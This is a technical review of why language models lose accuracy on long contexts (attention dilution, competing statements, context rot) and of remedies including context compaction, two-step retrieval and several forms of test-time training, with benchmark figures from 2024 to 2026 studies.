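*Let's (not) just put things in Context* (Bansal, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "score dilution" for the fall in attention to relevant evidence as distractors are added to the context. If a distractor's attention score before softmax is within 2 of the evidence's, it gets at least 13.5% as much attention as the evidence. With a hundred such distractors, the evidence gets at most 6.9% of the attention, and with a thousand it gets at most about 0.7%.

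The same reasoning shows how far the evidence must stand out to be safe. If the context has T tokens and every other token scores at least γ below the evidence, the evidence gets a share of at least 1 / (1 + (T − 1)e^(−γ)). This is at least 1 − ε whenever

γ ≥ log((T − 1)(1 − ε) / ε)

To guarantee that the evidence gets 90% of the attention (ε = 0.1), the margin must be about 9.1 in a context of 1,000 tokens and 13.7 in one of 100,000. The required margin grows slowly, by 4.6 for every hundredfold increase in length, but nothing guarantees that a frozen model's scores will spread out to match.

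The content of the other tokens can matter more than their number. If 32,000 other tokens all score 12 below the evidence, the evidence still gets 84% of the attention. If just five other tokens score the same as the evidence, it gets 17%. By this reasoning, five old refund policies could do more harm to a refund question than a few dozen pages about kettles.

These formulas describe one attention computation in one layer, but a model has many heads in many layers, and a single head that picks out the evidence can pass it on to later layers. The margin is also large enough for the worst case, in which every other token scores as high as the limit allows, so a smaller margin is often enough. A 7% share of attention does not mean a 7% chance of a right answer, because later layers can amplify a weak signal. The bound shows one way a model can fail on a long context, but only measurements can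 show how often models fail this way.

Bansal and colleagues also prove a limit on how much a model can gain from longer reasoning. Within a layer, each new reasoning token can carry no more of the evidence's signal than the share of its attention that falls on the evidence. If every reasoning token places little attention on the right line, generating more of them won't solve the problem.

One study tested whether Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion weights could find a one-line bug in a code repository or a single faulty entry in a log of bank transactions. Accuracy fell sharply as the surrounding code or log grew. Extra reasoning helped with short inputs but made almost no difference with the longest ones. As a remedy, the study proposes a form of test-time training that temporarily changes how the model computes its attention queries. In both tests, though, the added text closely resembled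 the target, so the results don't show whether accuracy fell because the input was longer or because it contained more text similar to the target.

### The first tests of long contexts

In early work on long inputs, Nelson Liu and colleagues (2023) described an effect they called "lost in the middle". According to *The Cognitive Divergence* (2026), models did best when the relevant information was at the beginning or end of the context, and accuracy dropped by more than 30% when it was in the middle. The 2026 paper attributes this to a common way of encoding position, which lowers the match between distant tokens. That could explain the advantage at the end of the context, but not the one at the beginning.

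In 2025 Hong and colleagues at the company Chroma tested 18 leading models and named the decline in performance with longer contexts "context rot". Both studies tested models that newer ones have since replaced. They also varied length and content together, as Liu (2026) points out in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, so they can't show which caused the decline.

### Losses despite perfect recall

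Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) tried to isolate the effect of context length in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*. They split short problems in mathematics, general knowledge and programming into the evidence and the question, then inserted up to 30,000 tokens of filler between the two. The filler at first came from essays by the programmer Paul Graham. In a separate test, they asked the models to copy out the evidence and question word for word.

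A model may be able to recite all the information it needs and still fail to use it. With filler added, Llama-3.1-8B copied 970 of 1,000 general-knowledge problems perfectly at 30,000 tokens, but its accuracy on them was 24.2% lower than without the filler. Du and colleagues report losses of 13.9% to 85% across the tasks and models they tested.

The researchers replaced the essays with spaces to test whether the text had distracted the models. Llama and the other small open model, Mistral-7B, still lost at least 7% on every task at 30,000 tokens. To test whether the distance between the evidence and the question also mattered, the researchers put the two next to each other, with all the spaces in front. Accuracy still fell by up to 20%.

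Finally, Du and colleagues masked the filler so that attention skipped it. The model then processed the same words as in the short version, but the position numbers jumped by 30,000 between the evidence and the question. Llama's score on the programming problems fell from 57.3% to 7.3%. The smallest loss among the eight combinations of model and task was 7.9 points. They concluded that length alone hurts performance.

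The larger commercial models in the study did much better. With 30,000 spaces, GPT-4o lost 7 points on school mathematics, 1 point on general knowledge and nothing on adding three numbers from a list. Gemini 2.0 gained 6.2 points on school mathematics. (The figures for Claude are hard to use because the paper prints the same row for two different tasks.)

### Neutral text and rival statements

Liu's experiment came to the opposite conclusion for retrieval, the task of finding a fact in the context and repeating it. Each context contained a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" and ended by asking for the river's code. Liu kept the length and the position of the sentence fixed and changed only the text around it:

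- Neutral filler consisted of random numbers, random words or one repeated sentence.
- Competing filler used the same sentence pattern with other codes, for keys drawn at random from 51 nouns.
- Masked filler was hidden from attention, as in the experiment by Du and colleagues.

The models were small, with 0.5 to 3 billion weights, and only some could handle the longest inputs. Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy stayed between 0.96 and 1.00 up to 32,000 tokens with neutral filler, but fell to between 0.11 and 0.21 at 8,000 to 32,000 tokens with competing filler.

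Liu also compared the probability of the right code with each kind of filler to its probability when the context contained only the evidence and the question. At 32,000 tokens, the probability was typically 99.6% of that baseline with random numbers, 30% with the same numbers masked, and less than 1% with competing statements.

Competing statements lowered accuracy mainly when they gave the river itself a different code. In contexts of up to 2,048 tokens with no such statement, accuracy was 0.97 to 1.00. With at least one, it was 0.25 to 0.52. Statements about other nouns made little difference.

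But nothing in these contexts indicates which of the river's codes is right. If the text gives the codes 4821 and 7305 in otherwise identical sentences, even a careful reader could only guess, and would be right half the time. Contexts of 32,000 tokens contained about 50 rivals on average, so a random guess would be right about 2% of the time. Much of the loss therefore occurs because the question has no clear answer. Because every context of 4,096 tokens or more contained at least one rival, the experiment can't show how well the models would have handled merely similar statements at those lengths.

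The experiment supports the idea of dilution. Liu measured the attention on the evidence in the eight heads that focused on it most. That attention explained 35% to 58% of the variation in the models' losses, while length explained 2% to 8%. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, the loss stayed near zero until the evidence's share of attention fell to about 0.35, then rose steeply. These are correlations, because Liu didn't change the attention directly to see whether the answers changed.

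### How far the two studies agree

The strongest evidence that length alone lowers performance came from experiments with masked filler, and Liu's results weaken it considerably. At 32,000 tokens, accuracy was 0.96 to 0.99 with neutral filler visible and 0.48 to 0.54 with the same filler masked. Hiding harmless text should not make a task harder. Liu attributes the drop to the huge jump that masking leaves in the position numbers, which does not occur in training. If this is right, masking caused at least part of the losses that Du and colleagues measured with masked filler.

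The two studies largely agree on retrieval. Du and colleagues also found that their models could still recite the evidence after thousands of tokens of unrelated text. The drops in performance they reported came when the models had to calculate or reason with the evidence, which Liu's main task doesn't require.

Liu did run a smaller test on MMLU, the general-knowledge questions that Du and colleagues used. With 4,096 tokens of filler, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored as follows:

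| Filler | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 59.1% |
| Neutral text | 57.5% |
| Masked text | 53.9% |
| Spaces | 36.0% |

Padding a prompt with spaces lowers performance even though spaces don't compete with the evidence, so Liu accepts that some forms of length hurt reasoning. But neutral text of the same length lowered scores by only 1.6 points, so the number of tokens can't explain the whole loss. Long runs of spaces may be harmful because they are unlike ordinary text.

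The essays that Du and colleagues used first give better evidence of a length effect, because they are visible, ordinary text and don't contradict the problems. With 26,250 tokens of essays in the context, Mistral's score on school mathematics fell from 70.6% to 35.5%. The essays may still have distracted the model, and Liu did not test visible filler on MMLU beyond 4,096 tokens. The evidence so far suggests that neutral text does little harm when a model only has to find a fact, but more when it has to reason. It is still unclear how much of the harm to reasoning comes from length alone, especially for large models.

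### Frontier models in 2026

The best models of 2026 can use far longer inputs than these small ones, but most still lose some accuracy. In June 2026 Anthropic published results on GraphWalks, a test that fills the context with a network of links between randomly named nodes. In the harder version (BFS), the model must list every node exactly a given number of steps from a starting node. In the easier one, it must list a given node's "parents", the nodes that link directly to it. Answers are graded by F1 score, which is high only if the list is accurate and complete.

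| Model | BFS, 256K tokens | BFS, 1M tokens | Parents, 256K tokens | Parents, 1M tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 91.1 | 79.4 | 99.96 | 97.5 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 85.7 | 74.3 | 99.9 | 95.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 85.9 | 68.1 | 99.3 | 83.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 73.7 | 45.4 | 90.1 | 58.5 |

Every model did worse at a million tokens, but the drop for finding parents ranged from 2.5 to 31.6 points. The drops within each row are more reliable than the differences between companies, because Anthropic corrected the scoring and the prompt for its own models and took GPT-5.5's scores from OpenAI. For later models, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) of September lists only ProgramBench under long context, which tests rebuilding whole programs and so involves much more than reading a long input.

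In GraphWalks the whole context consists of links in the same format, so a longer context also contains more competing links. *GraphNIAH* (2026) instead surrounds its material with distractors such as essays, code and Wikipedia text. When the context grew from 200,000 to 922,000 tokens, Gemini 3.8 Flash's score fell from 71% to 60%, while GPT-5.6 Luna's stayed between 38% and 44%. Neither change was statistically significant, although a real drop of 11 points would matter to most users. The kind of distractor made little difference. These findings are roughly what Liu's results would predict, but the two graph tests differ in too many ways to compare directly.

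Difficulty can matter more than length. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) kept its synthetic tasks at 128,000 tokens. Several leading models did well on the easier tasks, but scores fell steeply on the harder ones. *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (2026) gave models yes-or-no problems that needed a growing number of logical steps. GPT-5.5 remained accurate up to 16 steps, and Claude Opus 4.7 was close to chance at 22. The inputs were well within the models' context windows, but they grew with the number of steps, so the test can't separate the effect of length from the effect of additional steps.

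Older benchmarks can therefore overstate how well models handle long contexts. *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026) reports that frontier models have largely mastered RULER, long the standard test, but not OOLONG-synth. RULER consists mostly of finding and tracking items in a long text, while OOLONG-synth requires a model to classify many items in a long document and then answer questions about the totals. If a shop asks a model to find one clause in a long contract, the task is like RULER, but asking how many of last year's complaints mentioned late delivery is much closer to OOLONG-synth.

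Performance can also fall on ordinary questions about documents. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) tested 26 models at both 32,000 and 128,000 tokens. The median loss at the longer length was 10.4 points, though one model had no loss. Even a large model, Llama 3.1 with 405 billion weights, lost 26.5 points. Most models also invented more answers about things the documents didn't contain. GLM 4.5 Air's rate of invented answers rose from 3.4% to 12.4%. Many of these models are older than those in the GraphWalks table.

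Agents can also fail by stopping too soon. In *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search*, Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied four large open models that searched for hard-to-find information. As the searches grew longer, the models more often gave up or gave a wrong answer flagged as uncertain, long before their context windows were full. On the BrowseComp benchmark, 53.4% of Qwen3.5-397B's attempts and 58.2% of GLM-4.7's ended in one of these two ways.

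Hard questions need longer searches and produce more failures, so difficulty could explain a link between length and failure. But Xia and colleagues found that such endings were also common among failed attempts at questions the same model usually solved. The endings became more frequent as records of unsuccessful searching built up in the context, even among attempts of similar length. Telling the model to keep searching made almost no difference. For GLM-4.7, it lowered the share of these failures on BrowseComp from 58.2% to 57.8%.

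### Remedies that leave the weights alone

Du and colleagues got good results by splitting the work into two calls. In the first, the model reads the long context and copies out the parts relevant to the question. In the second, it receives only those parts and the question. The shop's assistant would first copy the 14-day rule from a long collection of documents, then decide the customer's case from a prompt of a few lines.

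On school mathematics problems padded with 26,250 tokens of essays, this method raised Mistral's score from 35.5% to 66.7%. It also raised the score without any filler, from 70.6% to 76.2%, so a few points of the gain are probably unrelated to length. GPT-4o gained less. On the harder of two question-answering tasks in RULER, its score rose from 68.4% to 72.4% at 32,000 tokens and from 63.2% to 65.4% at 128,000. On the easier task, the method made no difference at 128,000 tokens. The method also requires the first call to copy everything that matters, because the second call can't recover what the first leaves out, such as an exception for sale items.

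Liu recommends removing duplicates and resolving conflicts before the text reaches the model, but did not test either as a remedy. The closest evidence comes from comparing contexts with different numbers of rival statements. At 2,048 tokens, Qwen2.5-1.5B typically kept about 97% of the right code's probability with no rivals, 25% with one, and 3% with six or more. This suggests that a perfect clean-up could help greatly, at least for a small model on this task.

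The attention formula shows why it matters what is removed. Suppose the current 14-day policy appears once in the context, the old 30-day policy appears in three announcements, and all four statements get the same score while everything else gets almost no attention. The current policy then gets 25% of the attention. Removing two of the old announcements raises its share to 50%, and removing the third raises it to nearly 100%. But if the current policy is the one that appears three times, removing its two duplicates lowers its combined share from 75% to 50%. Resolving the conflict is better, but the software has to know which policy is current. The document filter that Hu and colleagues tested sometimes lowered accuracy, which shows that a model can't always make that judgment.

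Shortening the context during a long task has been tested more directly. Xia and colleagues compared seven methods with keeping the full history, using three search benchmarks. These are the average scores for the full history and four of the methods:

| Method | Qwen3.5-397B | GLM-4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the full history | 54.4% | 51.8% |
| Summarize at a set length | 59.3% | 60.4% |
| Drop all but the latest tool results | 60.1% | 59.9% |
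| Drop older results and also summarize | 62.9% | 60.2% |
| Give subtasks to separate agents | 64.9% | 57.5% |

All seven methods did better than keeping the full history, but the best one depended on the model. Part of the gain came from agents searching for longer when their context was cleaner. With separate agents for subtasks, Qwen3.5-397B used 57.4 tool calls per BrowseComp question, compared with 21.7 when it kept the full history. It gave up or guessed far less often, but ran out of turns or context without an answer on 30.4% of questions.

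The strongest models seem to lose little accuracy when their contexts are kept short, though they may also gain little. *You don't need long context* (Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on programming, search and long documents. The tests used frequent compaction to keep contexts short, typically between 16,000 and 50,000 tokens, and stored long documents as files that the model could read in parts. Accuracy fell little or not at all. Even when the models could take only one action before each compaction, their performance on long programming tasks did not collapse.

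Shortening the context can't remove every difficulty of a long conversation. *FronTalk* (2026) tested models on building web pages over many turns of feedback. A smaller context improved Claude 4 Sonnet's results in a sample of 12 conversations, but the model still did much worse than when it received its instructions in a single turn.

Developers can also leave the contexts long and discard the runs that go badly. Xia and colleagues had an agent attempt each question several times, discarded the attempts in which it gave up or said it was unsure, and chose an answer from the rest. This raised average accuracy by 2.6 to 4.9 points, depending on the model and on how they chose the answer.

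## Test-time training: temporary changes to the weights

Test-time training (TTT) changes some of a model's weights for the duration of one task, whereas summaries, filters and trimmed histories change only what the model reads.

Suppose the shop that labels messages "K" and "M" has ten old messages with correct labels. With in-context learning, it puts them in the prompt and relies on attention to infer the rule. With TTT, it also trains the model on them for a few seconds before using it to label the new message.

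### The general procedure

*The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning* (Akyürek, Damani and colleagues, 2024) describes the procedure for language models. Let θ₀ be the original weights and d the input, such as a long document or a question with its demonstrations.

1. Build a small training set D from d.
2. Start from θ₀ and take a few gradient steps that lower the total loss on D. This gives new weights θ_d.
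3. Answer with θ_d.
4. Discard θ_d and return to θ₀ for the next input.

If the training changes only a LoRA adapter, the last step just means removing the adapter.

Tandon and colleagues trace test-time training to a statistical method from the 1970s that finds the training examples nearest to each new input and fits a model to those alone. A model trained for one input only has to handle that input, rather than every input it might receive.

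The training set D doesn't need human labels. In 2020, Sun and colleagues adapted an image classifier by training it on an extra task made from the test image. AlphaProof, the Google DeepMind system that reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, first trained on easier variants of each problem written by a language model.

Text supplies its own exercises, because every token in a document is the right answer to the question of what follows the tokens before it. Training a model in this way on the text it is reading is known as dynamic evaluation. One early study, which Saka (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn While They Think?*, takes as a starting point, used it to lower a model's perplexity on Wikipedia articles from 18.3 to 16.4. (Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between.)

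### Training on the demonstrations

Akyürek and colleagues worked mainly on the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of puzzles with coloured grids. Each puzzle usually shows two to seven pairs of grids, and the same hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The solver has two attempts to apply the rule to a new grid and must get every cell right.

Two or three examples are far too few for ordinary training, so the researchers turned each puzzle into many small practice puzzles. With three demonstrations A, B and C, they hold out each one in turn:

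- B and C go into the context, and the model has to produce the output of A.
- A and C go into the context, and the model has to produce the output of B.
- A and B go into the context, and the model has to produce the output of C.

The two demonstrations in the context can appear in either order, which makes six tasks. A square also has eight symmetries (four rotations, each with or without a mirror flip). Applying each symmetry to every grid in a task gives eight versions of it, so the six tasks become 48. A rule like "blocks fall down" may become "blocks fall left", but the new rule holds for all the grids in that version. Akyürek and colleagues also shifted, enlarged and recoloured grids, and capped the total at 250 examples per puzzle. They then trained a separate LoRA adapter for each puzzle.

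Holding out demonstrations gives the model practice in using demonstrations, which it will have to do with the real question. In a test on 80 puzzles, a model with a billion weights solved 29 with the full method, 18 when the system trained it on single input-output pairs with nothing else in the context, and 13 when the system left out the rotations and other transformations.

On the full public set of 400 puzzles, the method raised the score of a model with 8 billion weights from 18.3% to 47.1%. The gain comes partly from the weight updates and partly from voting, in which the system solves rotated and flipped versions of a puzzle, undoes the rotation or flip in each answer, and submits the two most common answers. The researchers had already fine-tuned the model on synthetic puzzles of the same kind, so TTT added to a good deal of permanent training.

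With another team's model, the method reached 53.0%. Combining it with a system that writes programs to solve the puzzles raised the score to 61.9%, about the human average of 60.2%. The paper's own comparison already lists a higher score of 82.8% for OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model.

The experiment on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of 27 difficult language tasks, is a cleaner test because it used no prior fine-tuning and no voting. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 50.5% when given ten demonstrations per task in its prompt, and 57.8% when also trained on them. Training on single pairs gave only 51.5%, so most of the gain again depended on the held-out format.

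Twelve tasks improved by at least two points, and some, such as matching brackets, improved by much more, but two tasks got worse by at least two points. Accuracy on Boolean expressions, such as working out whether "not (True and False)" is true, fell from 85.7% to 80.4%. Akyürek and colleagues suggest that these problems need step-by-step calculation, whereas the training examples went straight from question to answer. They still consider it an open question why some tasks benefit and others don't.

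Using one adapter for all tasks made results worse on ARC but better on BIG-Bench Hard. ARC puzzles all look alike, so training on one can interfere with another. The BIG-Bench Hard tasks have different written instructions, and training on one sometimes helps with another. For example, practice at ordering five objects also helps with ordering three. For the shop, this suggests that one adapter could serve several labelling jobs if the instructions clearly distinguished the jobs.

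### Tuning the cache instead of the weights

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2026), in *Context Tuning for In-Context Optimization*, kept the held-out demonstrations but left the weights alone. Their main method, CT-KV, first has the model read the demonstrations in the ordinary way, which fills the KV cache. It then treats the stored keys and values as adjustable numbers and improves them by gradient descent. If Θ is the cache and Θ₋ᵢ is the cache with the entries for demonstration i hidden, the method looks for the Θ that minimizes

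Σᵢ −log p(yᵢ | Θ₋ᵢ, xᵢ; θ)

The weights θ stay fixed throughout. Hiding demonstration i stops the model from copying the answer yᵢ from the cache. The method also drops random tokens from the cache during training so that the result doesn't depend too much on any one of them. A variant, CT-Prompt, adjusts a soft prompt, which is the set of vectors that represent the prompt's tokens at the model's input.

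Lu and colleagues compared CT-KV with TTT on four benchmarks, using small models from GPT-2 to Llama 3 8B:

| Benchmark | Demonstrations only | TTT | CT-KV | TTT, then CT-KV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 small language tasks | 35.6% | 44.1% | 44.2% | 47.6% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 41.2% | 43.6% | 43.7% | 44.1% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 50.4% | 57.8% | 57.9% | 58.2% |
| ARC | 13.3% | 23.8% | 23.8% | 25.8% |

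CT-KV matched TTT in every test, with at most half the training time. The ARC scores are lower than those of Akyürek and colleagues because this test used a smaller model, without transformed puzzles or voting. On BIG-Bench Hard, CT-KV also raised the score of the larger Qwen3-32B from 63.1% to 69.1%. These results cast some doubt on whether the weights need to change when the material consists of demonstrations. Much of the benefit seems to come from training on the demonstrations, regardless of what the training adjusts.

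CT-KV also did better than plain demonstrations on two benchmarks, even when each demonstration had a 75% chance of containing a wrong answer. Most demonstrations are misleading at that error rate, so a good score partly reflects how well the model does without them. CT-KV can overfit, though, fitting the demonstrations at the expense of new questions. Without the hiding and random dropping, it scored 40.2% on MMLU, slightly worse than the untuned prompt.

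Context Tuning counts as context engineering, since θ never changes. But the tuned cache no longer corresponds to any words, so the shop's staff couldn't read it, correct a line in it or copy it to a different model. Context Tuning also requires access to the model's internals, as TTT does.

### Updating only the queries

A long document usually comes with no demonstrations to practise on, and the main difficulty may be that the model gives too little attention to the evidence. Bansal and colleagues designed query-only TTT for this case. The model reads the whole document once and stores its keys and values in a cache. The system then picks a random stretch of 128 tokens, measures how well the model predicts them using the cache, and adjusts only the matrices that produce queries. After 32 such steps, the model answers the question using the same cache.

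Changing other weights would alter the keys and values, so the system would have to reread the document after every step. Bansal and colleagues estimate that one such step on a 100,000-token document takes as much computation as generating 120,000 tokens.

A short calculation shows how changing a query can help. Suppose the evidence has key k* and receives a share a* of the attention, and the system lowers the loss −log a*. The gradient for the query q is

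(μ − k*) / √d

where μ is the average of all the keys, weighted by attention. A gradient step therefore moves the query towards the evidence and away from the average. Take q = (1, 1), k* = (1, 0) and one distractor with key (0, 1), and leave out the √d. Both keys score 1, so each gets half of the attention and μ = (0.5, 0.5). A step of size 1 changes q to (1.5, 0.5), and the evidence's share rises from 50% to 73%.

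This calculation assumes that the evidence token is known. In practice it isn't, so the system trains on predicting random stretches of the document, which is meant to make its queries better at finding the evidence too. The support for this is empirical. In bank transaction logs of about 9,600 tokens, the faulty entry received 25% of the attention after query-only TTT, compared with 4% when Qwen3-4B used its computation for extra reasoning. Accuracy was still only 8.4% with query-only TTT and 1.0% with extra reasoning. In logs of 512 tokens, extra reasoning was more accurate, at 36% compared with 28%.

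On two sets of more realistic tasks, Qwen3-4B averaged as follows:

| Method | LongBench-v2 subsets | ZeroScrolls subsets |
|---|---|---|
| Document in context | 27.0 | 18.4 |
| Same, with extra reasoning | 33.5 | 23.9 |
| Query-only TTT | 39.6 | 32.5 |

The paper's headline gains of 12.6 and 14.1 points for query-only TTT are over a model that answers immediately. Over a model that uses a similar amount of computation for reasoning, the gains are 6.1 and 8.6 points. They were largest on questions about long conversations and on questions whose evidence was spread across several passages. On meeting summaries, query-only TTT scored 8.6, slightly more than extra reasoning (7.7) but less than answering immediately (10.9), probably because finding one passage is not the hard part of writing a summary.

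### Training a model to expect updates

Ordinary training optimizes the weights to predict well without further updates, so it doesn't ensure that a few gradient steps on a new document will improve them. Tandon and colleagues therefore built these steps into training, in a method called TTT-E2E (for "end to end").

Write W₀ for the weights at the start of a document and ℓ_t(W) for the loss on token t with weights W. As the model reads, it updates the weights: W_t = W_{t−1} − η∇ℓ_t(W_{t−1}). The two kinds of training then minimize different averages over a document of T tokens:

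ordinary training: (1/T) Σ ℓ_t(W₀)

TTT-E2E: (1/T) Σ ℓ_t(W_{t−1})

In the second formula, the model predicts each token with weights already updated on the tokens before it. Training optimizes W₀ so that these updates work as well as possible, an approach known as meta-learning. Because the updates are themselves gradient steps, training has to compute gradients through them, which made it 3.4 times slower than usual on texts of 8,000 tokens.

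The full version updates once per thousand tokens. Its attention covers only the last 8,000 tokens, so anything older can affect the model only through the weights. A version with 3 billion weights predicted the text of 128,000-token books slightly better than a full-attention model of the same size, and processed them 2.7 times faster. Part of the advantage in prediction existed before the first update, so that part must come from how the researchers trained the starting weights.

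But a model can predict text well without remembering its details. Tandon and colleagues hid a pass key in 128,000 tokens of text and asked for it at the end. The model with full attention found it 99% of the time, while TTT-E2E found it 6% of the time, about the same as a model with the same short attention window and no updates (7%). The updates had compressed the text into the weights and lost the details. An assistant that uses TTT-E2E might adapt well to the style of a long supplier contract but be unable to quote the delivery date.

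Feng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *In-Place Test-Time Training*, kept full attention and started from existing models. Their method changes the last matrix W in some of the small networks that follow attention. After each chunk of text, it adds one term for every token:

W ← W + η v zᵀ

Here z is the activity that the current token produces in the network, and v is a vector built mainly from the tokens that come next. If "late parcel" comes up again, it produces nearly the same z, and the added term pushes the output towards whatever followed the first time. The effect resembles that of an induction head, but the association is stored in the weights instead of the cache.

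A model needs further training before it can use these additions. In the main experiment, this training used about 35 billion tokens. Feng and colleagues gave a comparison model the same training without the updates. On the long-context benchmark RULER, the updates raised Qwen3-4B's score from 74.3% to 78.7% at 64,000 tokens and from 74.8% to 77.0% at 128,000.

Ouyang, Cai and Hu (2026), in *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction*, found no such benefit when they ran the In-Place method under matched conditions. The two results may disagree less than they appear to, because Ouyang and colleagues averaged over lengths of 4,000 to 32,000 tokens, where Feng and colleagues had gained only about half a point on average. Ouyang and colleagues also changed what v contains, using the model's own internal state at the next token, and report gains of 2.9 to 4.1 points over four released models.

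### Updating a model as it reads

Most available models have had no such preparation. Saka tested what happens when they still learn from the text as they read it. Qwen3, Gemma and several other recent models read books and court opinions in chunks of 128 or 256 tokens, with attention limited to the last 2,000 tokens. After each chunk, Saka measured the model's loss on it and then took one gradient step. This step changed the same kind of matrix that Feng and colleagues had changed, in the last quarter of the layers. Saka reset the weights after every document.

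In models with ordinary softmax attention, the updates lowered the loss by 5% to 8%. Qwen3-1.7B improved on all 98 books. On 20 of them, extending its view from the last 2,000 tokens to up to 32,000 barely changed its average loss (3.093 to 3.091), while keeping the short view and adding updates lowered it to 2.922. Saka's explanation is that the updates shift the model's output towards the document's vocabulary and style.

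Hybrid models gained less than 1%. In three out of four layers, they replace softmax attention with a form of linear attention that updates a fixed-size memory after every token, using a rule much like a gradient step. They may therefore already get most of the benefit of test-time training. Two diffusion models, which write by filling in masked tokens, also improved, one by 8% and the other by 17% to 20%, measured by the loss used for diffusion models.

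Saka then tested whether the weights had also stored the content. A model answered questions about a document under three conditions: with the whole document in its context, with only the last 2,000 tokens, and with only the last 2,000 tokens after learning from the whole document.

| Test | Model | Whole document | Last 2,000 tokens | Last 2,000 tokens, with updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RULER, 4,000 tokens | Qwen3-4B | 84% | 32% | 31% |
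| RULER, 16,000 tokens | Qwen3-4B | 81% | 18% | 18% |
| RULER, 4,000 tokens | Qwen3.8-27B | 87% | 40% | 38% |
| BABILong, 16,000 tokens | Qwen3.8-27B | 67% | 23% | 23% |
| LongBench-v2 | Qwen3.8-27B | 64% | 42% | 44% |
| Subject of Supreme Court cases | Qwen3.8-27B | 65% | 40% | 40% |

The updates recovered essentially nothing. An early run on LongBench-v2 had suggested a gain of five points, but the gain shrank to 1.3 when Saka tested more questions. The Qwen3-4B results are more informative, because Qwen3.8-27B is a hybrid model that hardly responds to the updates. The test was also modest. The system took one step per 512 tokens in this test, so it took only about eight steps on a 4,000-token document.

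How can query-only TTT raise scores on long documents when Saka's updates do not? The main reason is that Saka removed the evidence from the context and left the weights to supply it. Query-only TTT keeps every key and value of the document in the cache, and the update only has to direct attention to the right ones. TTT-E2E, which also loses its older text, failed at recall in the same way. (Saka mentions TTT-E2E as a method that reports retrieval gains, but its pass-key results don't support that.)

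The cache may not explain everything, though. Saka also ran two tests in which the model learned from some passages and then answered questions with those passages still in its context, and the scores changed by less than half a point. One of the tests used MuSiQue, where query-only TTT raised Qwen3-4B's score from 17.1 to 30.5. The choice of weights to update probably matters too. Changing the queries can redirect attention, while Saka's updates act on the output of a later step. The methods also differ in the number of steps and in how the researchers chose the learning rate, so only a direct comparison could settle the question.

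### Writing facts and rules into the weights

In another set of experiments, Saka trained a model on one sentence at a time, such as an altered fact about a well-known person or place, to store it in the weights. A single gradient step had no effect. After 20 passes at a high learning rate, Qwen3-4B completed the original sentence every time but answered only 50% of rephrased questions correctly. With the fact in its prompt instead, it answered 83% correctly.

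Format mattered even more. After training on 100 facts written as plain questions and answers, Qwen3.8-27B correctly answered 78% of rephrased questions in that layout, compared with 53% when the fact was in its prompt instead. But when Saka put the same questions in chat format, the trained model answered 30% correctly, compared with 80% for the model with the fact in its prompt. Training had taught the model to continue a certain kind of text, and it could recall the facts mainly in that kind of text. This fits the earlier experiment on made-up registry codes.

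The training also damaged other abilities. After learning 30 facts in a row without a reset, Qwen3-4B's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 86.5% to 48.5%. Much of this drop was due to formatting, since 94 of 200 answers lacked the marker that the scoring program looks for. With more lenient scoring, the score fell from 86% to 72%. The facts also interfered with each other. Recall on rephrased questions was 23% after the whole series, compared with 50% for a fact learned alone. With the learning rate cut to one fifth, the model retained less than half as much, but the damage was almost as great.

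A different training target gave much better results. Saka used a game in which groups of three whole numbers either fit a hidden rule or don't. After training on the text of the rule, the model could recite it perfectly but could not apply it to new cases. Saka then used a form of context distillation, putting the rule in the prompt, having the model judge a set of cases, and training it to give the same judgments without the rule.

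The measure here is the chance that the model rates a fitting case above a non-fitting one, so guessing scores 0.5. Over 100 games, the results were:

| Model | No rule | Rule in the prompt | Rule trained in as behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.54 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| Qwen3.5-9B (hybrid) | 0.53 | 0.88 | 0.88 |

The models' ability to follow a different rule given in the prompt dropped by only one or two hundredths. In a separate test, training in one rule changed Qwen3-8B's GSM8K score by no more than 1.5 points. Saka concludes that the damage depends on the training target, not the size of the weight change. But the GSM8K comparison is uneven because it compares 30 facts in a smaller model with one rule in a larger one.

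Training Qwen3-8B with four times the learning rate and the correct answers as labels taught it the rule almost perfectly (0.995), but lowered its score for following a different rule from 0.77 to 0.59. An assistant trained this way might apply last month's refund rule even when the prompt contains a new one.

The method also depends on how good the model's judgments are before training. On CaseHOLD, which tests whether a model can identify what a court decided, Qwen3-8B scored 69.0% without training. Training on its own labels lowered the score to 65.5%, while training on 1,024 correct labels raised it to 77.5%. Saka also had models work out the hidden rule by asking yes-or-no questions, choosing each question for the information it was likely to give. Qwen3-8B identified the right rule in 80% of games, after about ten questions on average. In the other 20%, the system would have trained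 the model to follow a wrong rule.

Saka recommends keeping facts in an outside store that the model reads from its context, using a small adapter for behaviour, and testing for side effects after every change. The shop would keep the 14-day limit in a document, but it might be worth training the model to judge unclear complaints.

### Instability and forgetting

TTT can help or ruin a model depending on the size of the gradient steps. On short bank logs, query-only TTT found 28.0% of the errors at its best learning rate and 4.2% at a rate ten times as high. Saka's best rate for Qwen3 made a small hybrid model worse on all twelve books tested, and one diffusion model's loss rose from 9.3 to 41.6 on its first book. Smaller steps and a cap on the size of each update solved this.

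Researchers can tune the learning rate on spare examples with known answers, as Bansal and colleagues did for each dataset. A firm analysing a single contract has no such examples, so it would have to use a rate that worked for similar documents.

Tandon and colleagues ran into instability during training too. Steps based on a single token could become extremely large by chance, which is one reason they average each step over a thousand tokens. Updating the attention layers also made training unstable, so their method leaves those layers fixed.

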